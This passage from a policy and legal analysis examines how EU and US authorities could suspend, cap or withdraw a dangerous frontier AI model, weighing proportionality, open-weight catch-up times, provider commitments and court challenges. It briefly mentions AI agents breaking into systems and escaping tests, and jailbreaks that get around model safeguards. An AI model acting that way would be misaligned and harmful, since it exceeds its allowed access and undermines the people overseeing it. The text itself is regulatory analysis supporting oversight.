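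Suspending the whole model is also suitable, since no other public model has the ability. A milder measure makes suspension unnecessary only if it protects people equally well. The cap doesn't, because an attacker could save the model's work and restart it every hour, or steal a verified customer's account. The provider therefore can't use the cap to show that suspension is unnecessary, and the dispute comes down to whether suspension is excessive.

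Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspension costs users €150 million a week and stops all harm through this model, while limits cost users €10 million a week. If the limits stop 90% of the harm, their total weekly cost is €10 million plus a tenth of the expected harm, so suspension is the better choice only when the expected harm exceeds €1,400 million a week.

| Situation | Suspend if expected weekly harm exceeds |
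|---|---|
| No milder measure is ready | €150m |
| Limits stop half the harm | €280m |
| Limits stop 90% of the harm | €1,400m |
| No milder measure is ready, but attackers responsible for 70% of the harm would switch to another model | €500m |

The AI Office puts the chance of a €10 billion disaster at 2% a week, an expected harm of €200 million a week. It should suspend the model if no milder restriction is ready, but not if the cap would prevent at least half the harm. If it put the chance at 20%, the expected harm would be €2 billion a week, and suspension would be justified even if very effective limits were available. The office can only estimate these numbers roughly, but it can use them to decide which facts to find out first, and the most important here is how well the cap works.

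The right restriction can change within weeks. A suspension that is proportionate on Friday, when no filter exists, may be excessive three weeks later if one has become available. An order should therefore expire soon and have a fixed review date.

In June Anthropic objected to the suitability and severity of the American order, though US export law did not apply this EU test. It said that other models had the same ability, and that one narrow way around its safeguards did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company called the action disproportionate. If Anthropic's test results are right, its point about other models is very strong. The government may have had information it didn't share, but an EU authority would have to give its reasons.

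### If the weights are already public

The provider in this case can change the model for every user within hours, which it could not do if it had published the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that releasing weights permanently removes a developer's power to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. People can copy the weights, strip out the safeguards and run the model privately.

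An authority could still have the official download removed and order companies to stop hosting the model for paying customers. But those measures would mostly affect law-abiding users, while anyone planning an attack could keep a copy. An order to withdraw published weights is therefore much harder to justify than an order to suspend a hosted model. It makes most sense in the first hours after release, before many people have the file. After that, the authority would do more good by warning likely victims and helping them protect themselves.

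A rival may also release an open-weight model with the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long leading open-weight releases took to match the benchmark scores of earlier closed models. For five major releases, the delay ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December, Kimi was the best open-weight model overall, at the level the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

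Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October, compared with an average of four months for general ability between January and May. AISI's estimate of the hacking gap in the summer was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The time open-weight models take to catch up is counted from the closed model's release, not from the day somebody discovers the danger. The invented model had already been on sale for 60 days. By Raschka's figures, an open-weight model might match it 4 to 115 days after its release, and by Epoch AI's figures for hacking, four to five months after. These are rough guides, because an unforeseen ability may not follow a general benchmark. An open-weight developer might reach that ability early by accident or take much longer.

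Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. This is too pessimistic about the newest abilities. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. But Uren is right that the closed models' lead is temporary. Safeguards may also be weaker once an open-weight model catches up. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

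A restriction on one closed model can therefore gain weeks or months. If banks or hospitals can use that time to fix the weakness that the ability exploits, a three-month delay may prevent most of the harm. If nobody can fix it, the restriction mainly delays the harm, and the authority would need to persuade other governments and developers to hold back as well.

### If the company keeps using the model

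A suspension protects the public from other users, but the provider's staff may still run the model and may have a version without safeguards. Internal use is a real danger, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test.

The American order in June also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. EU measures against models mostly concern the market, and it is unclear how far they apply inside a company. In the invented case, the AI Office asks the provider to extend the commitments to its own use of the model. Staff may study the ability only on isolated computers, and the provider must keep logs and report any unexpected behaviour to the office within a day. The provider accepts because it wants to sell the full model again.

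The parties agree on the text of the commitments after about ten weeks, and the Commission makes them binding. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, it can reopen closed proceedings against a provider that breaks such commitments. That gives the provider a reason to keep them after public attention has moved on.

### Who pays for a restriction

Ordinary customers are usually the first to notice a suspension. A company may have built a model into its customer service, its accounting and dozens of small tools, some of which run unattended. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned after the June order that export controls could affect internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that automatically sends data to a restricted model. Businesses would have to find all of these to be sure of complying.

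A provider can reduce the loss by sending blocked requests to an older model. The filter Anthropic built in June sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, but it also caught more harmless coding requests than before. The effect on biology was greater. Anthropic later acknowledged in a post on its biology safeguards that requests to Fable 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. The company plans to give qualified researchers separate access.

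Defenders may lose the most from a badly designed order. The partners who used Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities lost it on the same evening as everyone else, and even the first to regain access waited two weeks. Criminals with other models could keep working. In the invented case, the exception for verified customers should cover security teams from the first day, even though this creates a few accounts that attackers would want to steal.

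A longer-term problem is that restrictions can discourage testing. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days because researchers at another company tested them and the government learned the results. Next time, a researcher might hesitate to write the report, or a provider might search less thoroughly for unforeseen abilities, since a provider that never searches has a clean record until somebody gets hurt.

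Authorities can reduce this incentive by being more lenient with providers that report their own findings and punishing those that hide them. They can also run the same test on every comparable model and restrict any that fail, so that a provider isn't protected by not knowing about a flaw. Making the first restriction small also helps, because a provider will more readily report a flaw if it expects a one-hour cap than if it expects to lose all its sales.

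### When to lift the restriction

The provider finishes its filter on day 19. It blocks the researcher's method in 99% of cases, the same rate that Anthropic reported for its filter in June. That isn't enough to lift the cap, because the figure covers only a known method and attackers will look for others. The AI Office and the provider agree on three conditions:

1. Independent testers, with the filter switched on, make 3,000 varied attempts to use the ability and all of them fail. The true failure rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000 for attempts like theirs.

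2. The provider's monitoring catches most of a set of secret attempts that the office makes through ordinary accounts. This matters because no filter will stop everything.

3. The organisations most at risk have had time to fix the weakness that the ability exploits.

The testers succeed twice in the first round, so the provider improves the filter and the testers start again. On day 60 the provider lets customers with a good record run the model for longer, and on day 95 the office agrees to lift the cap for everyone. The filter and the monitoring remain. By comparison, the American government took 18 days to lift its order on Fable 5, and the FAA took 100 days to let the 787 fly again.

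The office would also have to reconsider the cap if an open-weight model gained the same ability before day 95. Attackers would then use that model instead, while the cap would still inconvenience honest users, so it might fail the suitability test. Lifting a restriction when the danger has grown would be awkward, but keeping the cap would do little to reduce that danger.

Withdrawal never becomes necessary. It would have been the right choice if the filter had kept failing, the provider had been unable to separate the ability from the rest of the model, and few other models had the same ability.

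### From one finding to a written requirement

The AI Office can turn the demonstration into a standard test, so that finding the same danger in the next provider's model doesn't depend on a researcher, and set a score above which a provider must add safeguards before release. It could start by asking the companies that signed the Code of Practice to run the test voluntarily, which might take a few weeks. Revising the Code would probably take six months to a year. A formal European standard would take longer, since the Commission gave CEN 24 months for the one on magnets, and the permanent limit on dimethylfumarate came more than three years after the emergency ban.

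The June case led to a first attempt at a written rule. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for scoring jailbreaks, and published its draft for comment. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A government could use such a scale to tell companies in advance what would lead to a suspension.

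The scale has two weaknesses as a basis for law. The companies writing it are among those it would restrict, so they may be tempted to set the threshold for severe cases too high. It also measures ways around safeguards, but a provider has no specific safeguard against an ability it doesn't know about. An authority could still use the scale's question of how much a model adds to existing tools, which would be useful for any dangerous ability.

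In the invented case, the office publishes what its new test measures and what score counts as a failure, but it keeps the questions secret and changes them regularly so that providers can't train models to answer them.

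## How providers contest a restriction

The provider in the hypothetical case accepted each restriction because it wanted to sell its full model again soon. Another company might contest a restriction because it thinks the authority is wrong, or that losing the EU market would cost more than a lawsuit. It could comment before the decision, ask to see the authority's file, offer commitments, ask a court to suspend the measure, seek annulment and finally claim damages. The early steps will usually matter most because frontier models go out of date so quickly.

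### Commenting before the decision

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the same basic procedural rights as makers of heaters or toys, according to Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024). These rights come from Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's 2019 Regulation:

- The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure.

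- It must tell the company how to challenge the measure, and by when.

- It must give the company at least 10 working days to comment beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

The unexplained American order against Fable 5 would probably have failed the first of these requirements. EU courts can annul a decision solely because the reasons given for it are inadequate.

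A provider facing a fine has more detailed rights under the European Commission's 2026 regulation. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The answer can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

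The draft of March 2026 allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in EU competition cases. The Commission added a week and let providers object to the outside experts it appoints, but did not add an oral hearing. A provider can make most legal arguments in 40,000 words, but it can't easily question the evaluators in writing about how they ran a test.

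### Restrictions come with fewer safeguards than fines

Article 1 of the Commission's 2026 regulation limits the 21-day minimum and the detailed rules on the file to proceedings that may end in a fine. They do not cover a restriction under Article 93, which the Commission can request before it opens any such proceedings.

| | Restriction under Article 93 | Fine under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | At least 21 days |
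| Length of comments | No set limit | 50 pages plus annexes |
| Access to the file | No detailed rules, only the general right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | After the preliminary findings, with limits |
| Court review | Whether the measure is lawful | Also whether the amount is right |

A company could therefore lose its whole EU market with fewer guaranteed rights than one facing a modest fine. The time differs by only about a week, but the difference in access to the file could affect the outcome.

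A provider could try to get the fuller rights by refusing to comply with the restriction and waiting for the Commission to start fine proceedings. Suppose it has a worldwide turnover of €30 billion and makes a profit of €30 million a week from the model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €900 million, which the provider would earn in 30 weeks of refusing. Other laws deal with this by adding a penalty for each day of delay. The 2026 regulation mentions such "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that neither the draft regulation nor the AI Act specified when the Commission could impose them or how high they could be. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks.

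Refusing to comply would still be risky, because the Commission could fine the provider again and customers might leave a company that defied a safety authority. EU law treats a binding decision as final if nobody challenges it in time, so a provider that refused would also have to sue.

### Obtaining the file

A provider needs to see the evidence before it can challenge it. In proceedings to impose a fine, it can ask for the file once it has received the preliminary findings. The Commission must hand over every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed.

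Only a limited number of external lawyers, economists and technical experts, named by the provider, may see the unredacted file, and they may not pass on what they read. The engineers who built the model therefore can't check the most sensitive evidence about it. If the advisers find something important, they have a week to ask for a version that they can show the provider. The Commission grants this only if the provider can't defend itself properly without it. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from the advisers if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it.

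The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission and of the scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risks. This could lead to a dispute over the Commission's own tests. An authority has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but a provider can hardly argue that a test was unrepresentative without knowing what was in it. Letting the outside experts see the questions would be a sensible compromise, and the Commission's regulation seems to allow it.

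In a dispute over a restriction, the provider would have to rely on the Charter, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. EU courts can annul a decision if the authority withheld a document that might have helped the company's defence. The Commission would therefore be wise to follow its rules for fines even when they don't strictly apply.

### Offering commitments

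A provider that expects to lose, or can't wait for a decision, can offer commitments to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 93, it makes the offer during a structured dialogue. The AI Office decides whether to hold one, so the provider has no right to it. An offer may help even if the case continues, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine.

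Commitments are hard to escape later. In 2010 the Court of Justice upheld a European Commission decision that bound De Beers to its promise to stop buying rough diamonds from the Russian producer Alrosa. The court ruled that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. That was a competition case, but a court would probably reason similarly about an AI provider. A provider should therefore ask for an end date or a review before it signs, as the company in the invented case did with its conditions for lifting the cap.

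### Asking a court to suspend the measure

Suing the Commission does not suspend its decision. The provider has to ask the president of the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, for a suspension. It must show that its case is plausible, that it faces serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interest in a suspension outweighs the public's interest in keeping the measure.

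Lost revenue doesn't normally count as irreparable harm, since in theory the company can claim damages later, but the loss of a market can. In a case about slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) accepted that a complete withdrawal could do irreparable damage. Substitutes would very probably replace the drug, and its maker might be unable to restore confidence in it even if the alleged danger was later disproved. An AI provider could make the same argument more strongly, because its customers can switch easily.

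The provider will find it harder to win on the balance of interests. EU judges generally put public health ahead of money. In a related case, *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), the Court of Justice reasoned that an authority that had accepted a drug's harms because of its benefits may stop accepting them if it no longer sees those benefits. If the Commission has credible evidence that a model could cause a disaster, the court is unlikely to suspend the Commission's decision in full. The provider would do better to propose a milder restriction, such as a cap on unattended runs, and ask the court to impose it until the judgment.

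American judges consider similar factors when a company asks them to halt an order: the company's chance of winning, whether it faces irreparable harm, the harm to others and the public interest.

### Seeking annulment

A company has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, plus 10 days for distance under the court's rules. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If a national authority orders a restriction, for example on a compliant heater, the company challenges that order in the national courts. If the Commission then rules that the order was justified, the company can go to the General Court.

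An AI model's provider can probably challenge a restriction in court without waiting to be fined. DATUREX's *Recital 169* (2024) reproduces the part of the AI Act's preamble that opens "all decisions" of the Commission to court review. The Commission could argue that a restriction is not a decision, because Article 93 says that it may "request" one and uses the word "decision" only for making commitments binding. But EU courts look at a measure's effects, not its name, and a request that a company can be fined for ignoring is binding in practice.

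The General Court can annul a decision because the Commission had no power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. On scientific questions, the court checks whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, but it doesn't redo the assessment. It took this approach when Pfizer challenged the antibiotics ban. If the case concerns a fine, the court can also cancel, reduce or increase it.

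### Artegodan: twelve years of litigation over slimming drugs

Artegodan sold Tenuate Retard, a German slimming drug containing amfepramone, an appetite suppressant related to amphetamine. The European Commission had reviewed such drugs in 1996 and left them on the market with stricter instructions. In 1999, EMA's scientific committee concluded that they didn't work, because it now required evidence of long-term effectiveness for slimming drugs. On 9 March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs.

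In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance gave two reasons for annulling the Commission's decisions to withdraw the drugs' licences. The licences were national, so the Commission had no power over these drugs. Even if it had, it could not withdraw the licences without new data that raised doubts about the drugs' safety or effectiveness, and the committee had changed its standard without any new information about them. A later judgment, available on Lexploria, stated that the licence stands if the Commission can't show that a condition for withdrawal is met.

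The Commission appealed and asked for the annulment to be suspended in the meantime. The court's president refused in *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003), finding no urgency. The Court of Justice then dismissed the appeal in July 2003 under an expedited procedure, deciding it on the question of competence. Prescrire, a medical journal often critical of drug companies, warned that five of the ten suppressants withdrawn in 2000 might return to sale.

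Artegodan won, but the first judgment came 992 days after the Commission's decision. The open-weight models in Sebastian Raschka's comparison all caught up with earlier closed ones in under six months. If an AI provider had to wait as long as Artegodan did, hardly anybody would want its model by the time it won back the right to sell it. The provider could also ask for an expedited procedure, but even the one in the Artegodan case took nearly six months.

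The company then claimed damages. A claimant seeking damages from the EU must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, an actual loss, and a direct link between the two. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), 12 years after the withdrawal. *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* (Salvatore, 2017) concludes that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle the company to compensation. A court is especially unlikely to find a sufficiently serious breach if the authority had to apply unclear law to a complicated scientific question.

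An authority can act more quickly when it need not fear paying damages for an honest mistake. But this protection is hard on companies, because a court may refuse to suspend a restriction on the ground that they can claim damages later, even though that claim may fail. American law is no more generous to them, since the government is generally immune from claims over officials' discretionary decisions, even if the officials used their discretion badly.

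### Hearings before withdrawal in the United States

In the United States, a company is often in its strongest position when it can keep selling its product while it waits for a hearing. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and on the condition that a later trial confirm the benefit. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women did not confirm it. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing and kept selling the drug. At the three-day hearing two years later, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal.

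Some hearings are faster. The FDA took about 11 months to withdraw its approval of Avastin for breast cancer in 2011, and at the end of 2022 Congress simplified the procedure for drugs approved on early evidence. But if a legislature gave AI providers the same right to a hearing that Makena's maker had, it would also need to give the authority an emergency power. Otherwise, a provider could release several generations of models before the authority restricted the first.

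The CPSC had similar trouble with Zen Magnets, which sold sets of small, powerful magnets that adults used as desk toys. The agency began a case against the company in August 2012 because children were swallowing the magnets. An administrative judge largely sided with the company in 2016, but the commissioners overruled the judge the following year and ordered a recall. A federal court then threw out the order because one commissioner had publicly criticised such magnets before deciding the case. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2020, and Zen Magnets announced a recall in August 2021, nine years after the case began.

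The company also won a separate case in 2016 against the CPSC's rule on small magnets, because the agency had not properly supported its findings on injuries and on the rule's costs and benefits. So writing a rule is not always easier for an authority than proving a hazard.

Leachco, which makes an infant lounger called the Podster, has so far done better on the facts. The CPSC sought a recall in 2022 after infants had died using the product. Leachco's warnings told parents not to let babies sleep in it, and in July 2024 an administrative judge ruled that the agency's staff had not proved a defect. The company also argued that the CPSC's structure was unconstitutional, but an appeals court refused to halt the case on that ground. An AI provider could point to terms of use that forbid hacking. Criminals won't obey those terms the way careful parents may obey a warning, so the terms should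 carry less weight than Leachco's warnings.

### The X-car case

Carmakers are in an even stronger position, because the government has to prove its case to a judge from the beginning. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million X-cars, compact models such as the Chevrolet Citation. It argued that the cars skidded because their rear wheels locked too early under hard braking.

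GM won at trial in 1987 and on appeal in 1988. Many owners had reported skidding, just as many had reported broken wheels in the earlier case about GM's trucks. But while a broken wheel has plainly failed, any car can skid if the driver brakes hard on a wet road. The government therefore had to show that something was wrong with the X-cars in particular, and it couldn't. Publicity about the brakes had probably prompted some of the complaints, and accident records did not clearly show that X-cars skidded more than comparable cars.

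An authority can establish some failures of an AI model without comparing it to other models. For example, a model that breaks into a hospital's network during ordinary office work has clearly failed. But if a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, competing models do too, so an authority that presented a thousand complaints would still have to show that this model was worse. Running the same tests on every comparable model would provide that evidence.

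### Aviation orders and the end of Chevron

In aviation, a company usually contests an order after the FAA has issued it. The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it normally considers only objections the company has already raised with the agency. It can suspend the order in the meantime for good cause. Congress could use this as a model for AI, so that the authority can act at once and the company gets before judges within weeks.

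Courts can also overturn most federal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, when it rejected the vehicle regulator's decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency must look at the relevant data, consider the obvious alternatives and explain how the facts support its choice. An authority that shut down a model without discussing a filter or a cap would be vulnerable to this kind of challenge. But an agency that loses usually just has to reconsider, and it may reach the same decision with better reasons.

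Until 2024, courts deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, which is a serious problem for any agency that wants to apply an old law to AI. Whether a model is a "consumer product", for example, is a question of law, so the agency's opinion counts only as far as it persuades the court.

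*Loper Bright* leaves more room for broad safety terms. The court acknowledged that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by using the words "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. "Unreasonable risk" looks like such a term, although the ruling did not settle that. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating in a new AI law that the authority decides which risks are unreasonable.

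None of this would have helped Anthropic much in June. An export control order is the government's quickest tool against a frontier model and one of the hardest to challenge, because the 2018 export control law exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on hearings and court review. Anthropic would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or clearly outside the law.

### Arguments an AI provider could raise

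The Commission has not yet restricted a frontier model, so no EU court has ruled on the following arguments. Companies, trade groups and lawyers have already made several of them in public.

A provider would probably start by arguing that the test was unrepresentative. Thesis9 made a similar argument, though not in response to a restriction, about AISI's hardest hacking test, which ran without safeguards or defenders. The argument is strong if the authority relied on a single test under artificial conditions, since American judges have overturned decisions based on such evidence, as in the formaldehyde case. It is much weaker if independent evaluators have repeated the result on the version that customers use. The authority also doesn't have to show that the danger is common. If one user in a million could cause a catastrophe, testing what the average user does with the model is irrelevant.

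Anthropic publicly argued in June that rivals pose the same risk. In EU law, that is an objection to the suitability of a restriction. The argument is probably the provider's best factual one if people can already download an equally dangerous model. If the only dangerous rival is another hosted model, the authority can answer that it will restrict that one next. EU courts don't let a company escape a lawful measure just because the authority has been slow to act against a competitor.

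In response to the summer's break-ins, lawyers have argued that a model was never placed on the market. Barry Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is a strong objection to the withdrawal of a model that the company has never released, but it won't help a company that is already selling the model, even if the danger first appeared in a test.

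CCIA Europe argued in April that the Commission's implementing regulation goes beyond the AI Act by allowing interim measures against models. The argument is plausible, because an order to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as a procedural detail. Legislators wrote interim measures into the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, and could have done the same in the AI Act. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly passed in October, but a provider can still make this argument if the Commission uses the power against it.

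The Commission can reply with a 1980 ruling in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because the Commission could not otherwise have done its job effectively. Uuk defended the measures on policy grounds, as an application of the precautionary principle. That argument is less helpful in court, since the ruling on Italy's maize ban showed that precaution can't override the limits of a specific law. On balance, the provider has a slightly better case, but winning would remove only the emergency power, because an ordinary restriction rests on Article 93.

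Article 94 gives providers a right to be heard, though in an urgent case the hearing may come after the order. CCIA Europe's other complaint, that the interim power comes without this right, is therefore less convincing.

Trade groups have also objected to how the Commission may gather evidence. BSA argued that Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model but not to modify its internal state, and that access to the weights creates a risk of theft. The Act lets the Commission use "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to include weights. Turning off the provider's logs is harder to justify, since the provider also has a legal duty to keep the model secure. The final regulation allows logging to be turned off only as far as is necessary for the evaluation, which makes the measure easier to defend. If a court found the access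 unlawful, the provider would ask the court to disregard the results, and the Commission might have to repeat its tests.

A provider that has followed every rule can also rely on the narrow reading of Article 93, under which the Commission can't withdraw a compliant model. This argument has attracted little public comment, perhaps because no company has needed it yet. It could be the most valuable one a provider has, because it could succeed even if the provider conceded that its model is dangerous.
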